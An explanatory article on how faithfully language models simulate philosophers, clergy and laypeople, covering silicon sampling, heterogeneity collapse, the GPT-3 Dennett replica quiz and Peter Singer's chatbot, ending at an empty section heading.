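# How faithfully language models simulate moral philosophers, clergy and laypeople

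## What it means to simulate a moral deliberator faithfully

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow which. If its input begins with a description of a person, such as a Kantian philosopher, a parish priest or a retired nurse, it can answer a moral question in that person's manner. Researchers call this description a persona. A model that answers moral questions in place of a real person, or of a kind of person, is a simulated deliberator, and several of them form a simulated panel.

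Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the person or group it represents. It differs from being right, since a faithful simulation of a mistaken adviser repeats the mistake. Someone facing a decision about a dying parent can ask a language model to simulate a panel of two philosophers, a rabbi and a dozen fellow citizens, which few people could consult in person in one evening. The answers are useful as a panel's advice only if each simulated member gives the views of the real person or group it represents. Otherwise the user gets one model's opinion several times and may mistake the repetition for agreement among independent advisers.

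### Persons, professions and populations

A simulation may target a named person, such as the philosopher Peter Singer; a profession or tradition, such as medical ethics or Orthodox Judaism; or a population, such as U.S. adults. What counts as an error depends on the target. There is usually a fact about what a living philosopher would say, and researchers can ask her. A population has a distribution of opinions, and a simulation can match that distribution without correctly predicting any one person's opinion.

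Professions are hard to simulate because their members disagree. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with a panel of elite economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly leaned the same way as the economists' consensus, but did systematically worse where the economists were divided. Ethicists are very often divided on hard moral questions, and a simulated "ethicist" then has to take a side, report the majority view or reproduce the division.

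A program can also be built for one target and presented as another. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an example that predates large language models, a program called MedEthEx. It advises on a single dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each option on three duties (preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy), from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, and then states which option is right.

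In one training case, a patient with incurable cancer refused further chemotherapy because he had convinced himself he was cancer-free. Trying again to change his mind scored +1, +1 and −1 on the three duties, accepting his refusal scored −1, −1 and +1, and the correct answer was to try again. The program subtracts the scores for accepting from those for trying again, giving +2, +2 and −2. It then searches for the least specific rule that covers all the correct choices and none of the incorrect ones. From four of the 18 possible cases, it derived the principle that a refusal should be challenged if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

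MedEthEx's training verdicts came from the project's own ethicist and from the published intuitions of two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Anderson and colleagues held that their ethicist's views reflected a general consensus. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that MedEthEx approximates only the advice of the particular ethicist who trained it, because it needs one definite verdict for each training case and so cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. Anderson and colleagues had conceded part of this, writing that the system can learn only where ethical experts agree. The gap between one ethicist and the profession may be small for refusals of treatment, but on a contested question, a nurse who consulted such a program would get one ethicist's opinion presented as the profession's.

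### What has to match

Whichever target a simulation has, fidelity to it has several parts, and a simulation can have some without the others:

- Verdict: whether the simulation reaches the conclusion that the target would reach.
- Reasons: whether it gets there by the considerations that move the target, with the same weight on each.
- Spread of views: whether simulated members of a group disagree as much as the real ones do, and in the same pattern.
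- Links between views: whether an opinion on one question goes with opinions on others, or with traits such as age and religion, as closely as it does in real people.
- Response to argument: whether the simulation gives way to the objections that would move the target, and holds out against the rest.

Some researchers want a simulation to resemble people in how it works as well as in what it produces. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) contrasts a trustful stance, which works around the opacity of models by testing whether their behaviour corresponds to people's, with a distrustful one, which looks for parallels between the workings of the model and those of the mind. Behavioural evidence is sufficient for someone who wants to know what a rabbi would say, provided that it covers enough behaviour.

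A faithful simulation must match a deliberator's reasons as well as their verdicts. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both condemn breaking a promise to a dying friend. Suppose a simulated Kantian condemns it for a utilitarian reason, that it would distress the friend's family. If the friend had no family and nobody would ever find out, a real Kantian would still condemn breaking the promise, but the simulated one would not if its stated reason drives its answers.

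A simulation can match a group's average view exactly and still lose the disagreement within the group, a loss called heterogeneity collapse. Suppose ten ethicists are asked whether an act is permissible, and five answer 0 (no) and five answer 1 (yes). Their mean is 0.5. Each answer is 0.5 from the mean, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.5², or 0.25. If ten simulated personas all answer 0.5 instead, the mean is still 0.5 but the variance is zero. A reader of the simulated panel would conclude that ethicists are undecided about the act, when they are in fact evenly split between accepting and rejecting it.

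Even with the correct mean and variance, a simulation can be wrong about every individual. If five ethicists answer 0 and five answer 1, for example, a simulation that gives each persona the opposite answer still matches the group's mean and variance. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of silicon sampling, which uses many personas in place of a sample of survey respondents. Most evaluations of silicon sampling compare whole distributions, which doesn't show whether the model can predict any given respondent's answers.

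Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, report a real case close to that of the ten invented ethicists. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, impersonate each of 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The average ratings of humans and personas differed by 8.4 points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers, which Pizzochero and Dellaferrera count as a close resemblance. But the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was smaller among the personas by 14.7 and 12.2 points on average, even though each simulated philosopher's prompt stated that philosopher's own position in the debate. Human ratings were often spread evenly across the scale or concentrated near one end, while the personas' ratings formed a single hump. The survey covered scientific realism and the model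 is now old, but later models show the same narrowing on a wider range of philosophical questions. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, simulated 277 philosophers and found an average variance per question of 0.026 to 0.043, compared with 0.062 among the real ones.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's personas also gave more coherent answers than people did. On a coherence scale from 0 to 50, they scored 7.7 points above the physicists and 5.0 above the philosophers, because they more reliably accepted realist statements while rejecting the opposing ones. This is over-correlation, in which simulated views are more strongly correlated than real ones. It can occur even when the personas match people's answers on each question taken separately. Suppose ten ethicists split five to five on euthanasia and again on eating meat, and perhaps only three of the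 five who say yes to one also say yes to the other. Personas might reproduce both splits exactly but put the same five on the yes side each time, creating two groups that disagree on both questions. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested for this directly by measuring how much of the variation in opinion a single underlying dimension accounts for, across 28 models and 52 survey items.

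How simulations respond to argument has been studied less than other aspects of their faithfulness. Philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) complained that model answers change too easily and lack "weight", and several described how easy it was to talk a model into contradicting itself within one session. They were discussing 2024 language models in general, not personas of particular thinkers. Their complaint still matters for simulation because a philosopher's commitments consist partly in which objections she will not yield to, and a questionnaire that includes each question only once cannot show whether a simulation would resist any objections.

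Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, sorts persona modelling into levels. Lexical mimicry uses the vocabulary and stories that people associate with a group. Attitudinal mimicry approximates the group's average survey answers. Structural reconstruction reproduces the group's trade-offs, priorities, internal disagreements and reactions to conflicting interests. Neuman thinks only structural reconstruction would justify treating personas as serious simulations of moral reasoning. He proposes testing for it with people whose traits suggest conflicting views, such as a religious progressive or a poor conservative, because a single stereotype cannot generate their answers. He adds that, however faithful the simulation, a government that owes a community a consultation cannot meet that obligation by asking a model what the community would say, because people have political standing as well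 as opinions.

### Conditioning a model

Conditioning means giving a model information about its target. The simplest way is through the prompt, the text that comes before the question. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word based on all the words so far, so changing the earlier words changes how the text is likely to continue. For example, "home" is a more likely next word after "Can you come" than after "Can you eat". In the same way, a persona in a prompt, which can be anything from one line to a whole dossier, makes some moral answers more likely and others less likely.

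Retrieval adds a step in which a program searches the target's writings for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt. This suits people who have written a great deal. For people who have not, researchers can interview or survey them and put their answers in the prompt instead. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with two-hour interviews of 1,052 Americans. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on texts or answers from the target or similar people. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the new tendencies persist without a reminder in the prompt.

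Developers have normally post-trained the model before it simulates anyone, to make it helpful, safe and agreeable to the people who rate its answers. When the conditioning on a persona is weak, the model falls back on a generic model voice, which has much the same views and style whichever persona the model has received.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named silicon sampling and set its first standard of success in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. People who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so the study took the backgrounds of real respondents from national election surveys, wrote each one as a short first-person backstory, and had the model supply only the vote. In symbols, P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), where V is a vote and B a backstory. The survey fixes how common each backstory is, P(B), and the model estimates how a person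 with that backstory votes, P(V | B).

The method stands or falls with that second quantity, and Argyle and colleagues proposed the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model mirrors the relations among ideas, attitudes and social background within human groups. They set four criteria:

- Social Science Turing Test: readers cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
- Backward continuity: readers can infer key facts about the persona from the response.
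- Forward continuity: the response follows naturally from the conditioning text in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: the responses show the same relations among ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

GPT-3 did well by these standards. Readers judged 61.7% of human-written word lists about the two American parties to be human-written, and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Simulated and reported votes in three presidential elections correlated at 0.90 or higher, but the 2020 correlation was 0.02 among people who leaned toward neither party. Party labels provide no information about these people, who resemble the thoughtful moral adviser more than strong partisans do.

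Some of the criteria are too easy to meet to be a good test of simulated moral deliberators. A skilful caricature could satisfy the first three, and backward continuity favours caricature, since exaggerated views make a persona easier to guess. The fourth, pattern correspondence, is more demanding and covers links between views. None of the four covers how people change their minds in response to arguments. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and they stated that fidelity in their sense does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

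### Baselines

An accuracy score means little unless we know what a worse method would have scored. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then asked both the person and the twin new questions across 19 studies. They measured accuracy as one minus the gap between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether participants who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too.

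| Source of the simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

With the full dossier, the model's accuracy is 0.748, compared with 0.734 when it has no information about anyone and 0.629 for random answers. The dossier therefore adds only 0.014. Its benefit looks larger in the correlations, though Peng and colleagues themselves call 0.197 modest.

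Another useful baseline is to give everyone the most common answer, which ignores individual differences. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, Park and colleagues found that random guessing matched people's answers 35% of the time, the most common answer 59.3%, and personas with only demographic facts 60.4%. In a smaller group of 200 participants, the demographic personas' answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to the person's. They matched a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time, and the actual person 61% of the time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a text-labelling task, where the choice of model mattered more than the choice of expert persona. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.68 to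 0.90 between different expert personas on the same model, but only 0.48 to 0.64 between different models given the same persona.

A simulation can't reasonably be expected to match a person's answers much more often than the person repeats them. Park and colleagues' participants repeated their survey answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. Researchers therefore often divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency, and readers can mistake the result for plain agreement. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that a widely quoted 85% for interview-based agents is such a ratio. It adds that the figure concerns questionnaires and tasks, and is no evidence that an agent could pass for the person in conversation with people who know them, or keep doing so over time.

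A simulation can predict someone's moral answers only as reliably as she gives them, and people are less consistent on hard cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Where nearly everyone agreed, people almost never changed their answer. On controversial pairs they departed from their usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard. A simulation that matches someone on nine hard cases in ten may therefore match her as well as she would match herself if asked again. Matching her on easy cases is weak evidence of a faithful simulation, since almost anyone would give the same answers.

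### Philosophers, clergy and laypeople

These difficulties vary across the people a moral panel might include. Most laypeople leave no record of their moral views, so researchers who want to simulate them must either collect those views or rely on demographic facts and accept the stereotypes that come with them. But large surveys show how opinion divides across the population, so researchers can at least check whether a simulated public has a similar spread of views.

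Clergy leave a record in sermons and rulings, but they hold an office and are accountable to a tradition. A priest may privately doubt a teaching he is bound to give, so the designers of a simulation have to decide whether it should reproduce his own views or the teaching his office requires. Much of what he says also depends on the circumstances of the person he is speaking to, which the texts don't record. His standing to answer comes from the rules of his tradition, and a model can't acquire it by producing similar wording.

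Philosophers publish their arguments, so a reader can compare a simulation's reasons, as well as its verdicts, with a written source. But the published record covers only the questions they chose to write about, and sometimes gives views they later abandoned, so answering a new question requires extrapolation. There is also no outside check on whether the extrapolated answer is true. When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, as Schuster and Kilov observe, a biopsy can settle it, but philosophers and religious leaders have nothing comparable. Researchers can still ask the philosopher, or people who know the work well, whether the philosopher would give that answer.

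## A model trained on Daniel Dennett's writings

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained a version of GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They put the same ten questions to Dennett and the model, then asked 425 people, 25 of them experts on Dennett, to pick out his answers. The team had tried the method earlier on Immanuel Kant, but Dennett was alive and could comment on the results.

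### Building the quiz

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) reports in the blog post *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the model, nicknamed DigiDan, was trained on 15 books and 269 articles, most of Dennett's philosophical work. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) describe how they prepared such texts in pilot runs. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand because they assumed these would make the output look less human, and they split the rest into pieces of up to about 750 words, the longest the model could learn to produce.

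For the quiz, the researchers labelled each question as an interviewer's and followed it with Dennett's name, so that the most likely continuation was an answer from Dennett. Eric Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Results*, describes how they selected the answers. If Dennett's own answer was X words long, they cut the machine's at the end of the first sentence to finish after X − 5 words. They discarded about a third of the machine answers for being shorter than X − 5 words or containing the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", and kept the first four that remained, regardless of quality. They also made quotation marks and dashes uniform, so that nobody could guess from the punctuation which answer was Dennett's. Schwitzgebel later found that three of the 40 machine answers had the wrong length, but leaving out the affected questions would not have changed the overall result much.

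Keeping the first four answers mattered because picking the best of many would have made the quiz a test of the researchers' own knowledge of Dennett as well as of the model. The cutting rule still left one clue, since Dennett had written his answers to end where they did, while the model's stopped at the end of an arbitrary sentence.

### Who could pick out Dennett

Each question came with five answers, one from Dennett and four from the model, so blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

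| Group | People | Questions | Average correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 5.1 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 4.8 | 48% |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 5 | 1.2 | 24% |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser expected the experts to get at least 80% right. No expert got all ten right, one got nine, and most got between three and eight. The blog readers did nearly as well, but they were not a general audience, since 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The online participants knew only that one answer to each question came from a well-known philosopher. People who don't know Dennett's views can only look for signs of machine writing, and these participants found almost none, even though they were offered a $1 bonus for getting three right.

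The experts' 51% includes a good deal of luck. Suppose an expert recognises Dennett's answer on a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected success rate is k + 0.2(1 − k), which equals 0.51 when k is about 0.39. To reach 80%, k would have to be 0.75. Real experts probably ruled out the worst answers and chose among the others.

The format also made Dennett's answers harder to identify. Each question had one answer from Dennett and four from the model, so a single convincing model answer could be enough to mislead an expert. The experts would have been right more often with only one model answer to reject, and probably less often with 20. They also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, and on average they rated his own answers significantly higher.

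### The man or his school

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose a particular machine answer than Dennett's. One was whether human beings have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that the questioner had already illustrated the answer, because someone who can ask for reasons and consider whether they are persuasive has a kind of freedom she would hate to lose. If she lost it, he added, "We'd have to institutionalize you." The most popular machine answer called the question huge and complex and said there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Eleven of the 25 experts (44%) chose it, according to *Results*, and at most ten chose Dennett's.

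Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, meaning he thought people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Schwitzgebel describes the model's answer as a standard compatibilist talking point, which explains its appeal to people who knew Dennett's position. But the answer doesn't commit to the view that people have free will. An opponent of compatibilism could begin the same way, then argue that we lack the kind of freedom that matters. Dennett, by contrast, gives an argument in his reply. He identifies a capacity, responding to reasons, and points out that the questioner is using it and would not want to be without it.

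The quiz could not show whether the model imitated Dennett himself or his school of philosophy in general, because all the wrong answers came from the same model. A better test would mix in answers by other compatibilists, or by a model trained on one of them, and see whether experts could still pick out Dennett's. It would also include GPT-3 without the extra training, to show how much his books had added. In pilot runs with a smaller version of GPT-3, Strasser and colleagues informally judged the answers substantially worse without that training.

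On the other question, whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs, the model came closer to Dennett's views, though to those he held when he was younger. Eleven experts chose a machine answer which claimed that some existing robots have beliefs and desires, and which cited the robotics work of Rodney Brooks at MIT, a favourite example of Dennett's. Eight chose another machine answer, one of the three with the wrong length. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, in which he wrote that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they cannot act on them, and recommended the old-fashioned method of having a baby.

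In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett argued that to have beliefs is simply to be something whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to it and assuming that it acts rationally. He explicitly included chess computers. Late in life he became much more sceptical about AI, but he expressed those doubts in only a small part of his work. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests that the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's writings than Dennett's own answer. Dennett's answer also didn't fully reflect his views in 2022. He told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, since he still regarded chess computers as very limited agents to which we can attribute beliefs.

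A model trained on writings from a philosopher's whole career produces something like an average of her views over time, which can differ from what she thinks now. Someone who wants her advice usually wants her current view. Schwitzgebel thinks developers could give recent writings more weight, at the risk of strange or unstable answers if the model relies too heavily on a small amount of text.

### Dennett's own verdict

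Dennett told Vice that most of the machine answers were pretty good, but that a few were nonsense or plainly got his views wrong (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*). He said a few of the best were things he "would sign on to without further ado".

Dennett's own opinion is a more direct check on content than the quiz, because he can say whether he believes an answer, while experts can say whether it sounds like him. But he gave only a general impression, so nobody can compare his judgments with the experts' votes answer by answer. Agreement is also a weaker standard than prediction, because a philosopher may accept a sentence she would never have offered. Despite the good answers, Dennett called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted laws against some uses of such systems.

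### What an indistinguishability test leaves out

An indistinguishability test measures how often judges fail to tell a simulation from its target, so the result depends on the judges and the samples they read as well as on the simulation. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, reports from informal trials that frontier models are very good at separating real human passages from machine-written imitations. Answers that misled Dennett experts in 2022 might not mislead a 2026 model acting as a judge.

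Judges may also rely on clues that have little to do with a philosopher's views. One reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's results took Dennett's line about institutionalising the questioner for a typical GPT-3 change of subject, while another had identified him by that sort of remark. A third noticed that the real Dennett used first names for people he knew. A simulation could state his views accurately or inaccurately whether or not it got such details right.

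The test also provides little evidence of how well the model reproduces Dennett's arguments. A short paragraph has room for a conclusion and a characteristic phrase, but seldom for the reasoning behind the conclusion, and the judges could not ask for it. Schwitzgebel stressed that the quiz was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions the machine. He had no doubt that experts would soon have recognized the model as a machine if they could have conversed with it at length.

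The quiz also doesn't test whether the model answers consistently. Strasser and colleagues asked the Dennett model four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None accepted that AI could in principle be conscious while objecting to the term "phenomenal consciousness" as misleading, as Dennett could have done. Any one of the four might look plausible enough to win votes in a quiz. A user who asks once gets one of them more or less at random, with no sign that the next could contradict it.

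The researchers could make the answers more alike by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. In the pilot runs, lower temperatures also seemed to produce more bland and evasive answers, such as ones beginning "There is no easy answer to this question", which can be consistent without conveying Dennett's views.

How a model handles new problems is the hardest thing to test. The quiz covered subjects Dennett had written about at length, such as consciousness, God and free will, so a model could do well by recombining what he had written. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of his teacher, describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty, in which a perfectly faithful replica could only quote, while one that strays too far from the texts becomes random or generic. A panel of simulated advisers has to go somewhat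 beyond the texts, since few users will bring a dilemma that the philosopher has already discussed in print. Researchers could test how well a model does this by training it on everything a philosopher wrote before a certain date, asking it about a problem she first took up later, and comparing its answers with what she went on to write.

### Replicas after GPT-3

GPT-3 was weak by present standards. It could handle only about 1,500 words at a time, including both prompt and answer, and kept no memory between uses. Double negatives were likely to confuse it. Strasser and colleagues judged the better answers from their smaller pilot model nearly comparable to a first-year student's account of Dennett. GPT-3's successors are far better at conversation. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a live Turing test in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the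 time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. The model only had to pass for a human, which is easier than passing for Dennett among people who know his work.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Dennett experiment with a 2025 or 2026 model, on him or any other philosopher. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on the GPT-3 study for its account of how well models imitate philosophers. Dennett had agreed to the project on condition that no third party would have access to the replica and that it would not outlive him. The team deleted it after his death, according to *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025).

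In the most similar later experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), models and trained writers imitated well-known novelists and other literary authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers, who did not know which passages came from a model, strongly preferred the human imitations when the model had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the same readers judged the model's imitation closer in style about 74% of the time. Schwitzgebel thought in retrospect that the Dennett model had captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked his wit. If current models can also learn the style, experts would probably find a new quiz harder, and their failure would be even weaker evidence that the model had the philosopher's views right.

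Later work has begun to score these abilities separately. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the posts and messages of real people and the speech of fictional characters, and labelled each item by the ability it mainly required, such as consistency of opinion, logical reasoning, memory or tone. The models were evidently much better at recognising a person's reply than at writing one. When they had to pick the real reply from four, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a successor to GPT-3, was right 47.5% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%. When they had to write the reply themselves, GPT-5 rated how closely each reply matched the real one in opinion, logic and style, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 itself scored highest, with 2.13, and even that may be generous because it was judging its own replies.

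The questions that Strasser and colleagues raised in 2022 become more pressing as replicas improve. They asked what control authors or their heirs should have over models trained on the authors' work, and when anyone may present such a model as representing the author's view. They worried that students would consult the replica instead of the books. They also recognized that experts can be wrong about what an author would say, so a replica might convince them and still be wrong. The robot question had already produced such a case. They advised checking every output against the original texts, which requires users to know those texts well.

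Dennett's replica stayed private, but Peter Singer's chatbot, which Häyry (2025) interviewed in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, is available online. Karpus and Strasser point out that a book gives readers the author's own words and leaves the interpretation to them, while such a chatbot generates new words for each user and so does part of the interpreting before the user has read anything.

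## Peter Singer's chatbot and who speaks for a philosopher

Peter Singer AI, or PSai, is a public chatbot that answers questions as Peter Singer might. Singer is an Australian philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation* (1975) and for arguing that affluent people should give far more to the poor. He is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by their consequences for well-being. He helped to develop the chatbot and has publicly discussed some of his disagreements with its answers. After its answer about experiments on roundworms differed from his, the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry asked whether Singer or the chatbot was the better guide to Singer's philosophy.

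### How the chatbot was made

Sankalpa Ghose, who built PSai, met Singer in October 2023 at a Princeton conference on AI and animals and showed him a first version on a phone. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) describes how Ghose and his collaborators developed the chatbot. They collected Singer's writings and interview transcripts, and used retrieval to supply a language model with relevant passages from them. Ghose also wrote detailed instructions about the persona's character, priority topics and safety limits. The model still writes every sentence, so it can answer in its generic voice when the retrieved passages don't settle a question.

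Singer, Ghose and some colleagues tested the bot informally, and Singer commented on whether he would say what it said and, if not, what he would say instead. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose recalls that Singer found one early dialogue accurate about his views but less direct than his own writing. Singer also disliked the word "delves", which he never uses. Ghose changed the instructions to address both points. Paying subscribers to Singer's newsletter tried the bot for two weeks in the summer of 2024, before its public release that autumn. By January 2025, people in 100 countries had exchanged more than 80,000 messages with it.

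Singer (2024), in *Introducing Peter Singer AI*, presented the chatbot, PSai, as a way to discuss his ideas with a program that asks challenging questions in return. He later told the Inter-American Development Bank that people all over the world email him for his views, and that the bot can reach many more of them than he can. His Australian publisher worried that free summaries would reduce book sales, but Singer cared more about making his views accessible. He also thought AI could help nurses and doctors learn which ethical questions to ask, but did not expect it to give them definitive answers. Some users probably do want answers, since PSai's website suggests "Advise me" as a topic.

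### The roundworm interview

Häyry interviewed the bot on 1 December 2024 about *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm roughly a millimetre long that scientists use in basic research. The worm meets several proposed criteria for sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. Häyry asked whether scientists should, as a precaution, halt all work on the worm or put that work under strict ethical scrutiny.

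The bot answered that the worm's sentience was still debated, and that it would be prudent to consider ethical scrutiny but not necessarily to halt the research. Häyry replied that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and the bot accepted his definition. When he asked about the benefits of basic research, the bot gave a utilitarian answer, saying that research might be justifiable if it promised significant advances and did minimal harm. Later he asked why scientists may expose worms to smells the worms avoid when he may not do the same to people. The bot replied that people are clearly sentient and so have stronger protections, and that any harm needs a significant benefit to justify it.

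Singer read the conversation and told Häyry by email that the bot had got nothing really wrong, but he was puzzled that it had brought up the precautionary principle. He thinks utilitarians should not treat it as a separate principle. He sees it as a reminder not to ignore very small probabilities when an action will probably do moderate good but carries a slight risk of disaster. Suppose a new chemical has a 99.9% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 0.1% chance of doing 100,000 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100,000, or about −90. A utilitarian who does this calculation will reject the chemical without needing a separate principle, but someone who treats 0.1% as zero will approve it. A bad smell in a dish of worms is not obviously a risk of this kind.

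Singer would also have been firmer than the bot. He thinks it unlikely that a creature with only a few hundred neurons can feel pain, though he accepts that nobody can be certain. He would have disputed Häyry's claim about smells, since farting in public is not a crime, and an experiment that exposed people to a disgusting smell might be permissible if they could easily move away. Häyry had also described himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. Singer objected that a strict negative utilitarian would have to oppose giving one person a momentary pinprick even if it greatly increased the happiness of billions. The bot had called Häyry's outlook "thoughtful and radical" and asked him what practical steps people might take.

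The bot's verdict was close to Singer's, since both would let the research continue. Its reasoning was less faithful, because it used a principle in a way that he rejects. Its responses to argument were also less faithful, because it did not challenge several claims that he would have contested.

### The exchange on the medical ethics blog

In January 2025 Häyry, Ghose and Singer each wrote a post about the interview for the blog of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which BMJ publishes. Häyry wrote that the bot had first defended the research on utilitarian grounds and had warmed to precaution only when he pressed it. The published transcript runs more nearly the other way, with precaution in the first reply and the utilitarian comparison later. In either order the bot was more cautious than Singer, and Häyry built an argument on the difference:

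1. Singer's published work may favour more precaution than Singer himself now accepts.
2. The natural response is that Singer has the last word, because the bot only approximates his ideas.
3. But Singer is also interpreting when he says what his earlier views amount to.
4. His present interpretation therefore needs some further reason to count as the authentic one.
5. Without such a reason, a well-trained bot could tell us where the whole body of work points, and a philosopher who disagreed might be standing in the way of his own philosophy.

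According to Häyry, those who maintain such bots can either keep editing them to match the philosopher's latest convictions or use them to challenge those convictions with evidence from his accumulated work.

Ghose answered that PSai is a kind of portrait. Its reluctance to confront people came from his own instruction that it should "aim to provide excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times". He suggested that the Singer Häyry knows privately may differ from the public figure who invites everyone to engage with his ideas. In a note to the interview, he said the bot is also mild because some users try to manipulate it into making controversial statements that would misrepresent Singer if taken out of context.

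In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) conceded that philosophers sometimes stand in the way of their own ideas. He thought Hegel may have done so, if his salary from the Prussian state kept him from seeing the radical implications of his ideas, which Marx and others drew out after his death. But Singer is alive, and if the bot contradicts him, he can reply that his past writings might suggest a different answer "but I was mistaken", and explain why. Readers can still reject his explanation and prefer the bot's answer. He concluded that the bot makes changes in his views more transparent, so he cannot stand in the way of his own philosophy.

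He also defended the friendly manner as a default, because he speaks more bluntly to a colleague than to a high school student and the bot often can't tell which it is talking to. That defence doesn't fit the roundworm interview well, because the bot stayed just as accommodating after Häyry had cited research on sentience in crustaceans and listed his philosophical commitments.

### What a simulation of Singer could aim at

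The three men were partly discussing different things. A simulation of a philosopher can aim at any of these:

- The published work: what the author's writings state or imply.
- Present opinion: what the author would answer if someone asked today.
- Reflective opinion: what the author would conclude after considering the relevant facts and the best objections.

A philosopher's writings can differ from the philosopher's own views, so it makes little sense to call a simulation faithful without saying which it is faithful to. The Dennett model's answer about robots with beliefs arguably matched his writings but not his views.

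Singer's views on oysters show how much the targets can differ. As Slate noted, he approved of eating oysters in *Animal Liberation*. He advised against it in later editions, but by 2010 he again saw no good reason to avoid them unless new evidence of pain emerged. In *Talking with Peter Singer, Hero to the Animal Rights Movement* (Schiffman, 2023), he said it was very unlikely that oysters can feel pain. A program that searches all the editions could find support for either answer, so someone who wants a bot to represent the published work has to decide which edition counts, or how much weight to give each one.

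The same history gives Häyry's first step some support, since Singer once gave oysters the benefit of the doubt and advised readers to spare them. But what he wrote about roundworms is evidence against it. In *How insects could be more conscious than we realize*, Singer (2016) discussed research suggesting that insects have brain structures that could support experience, and wrote that jellyfish and roundworms lack such structures. He was relying on the work of a scientist and a philosopher, and he might have changed his mind on new evidence, but the column is no more cautious about roundworms than his email was. The bot's caution could have come from Häyry's question, which mentioned precaution, from the instruction to be friendly, or from the underlying model's tendencies. A disagreement between a bot and its author is evidence about the author's writings only if the writings caused it,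 and nobody has shown that they did here.

### Whether the author has the last word

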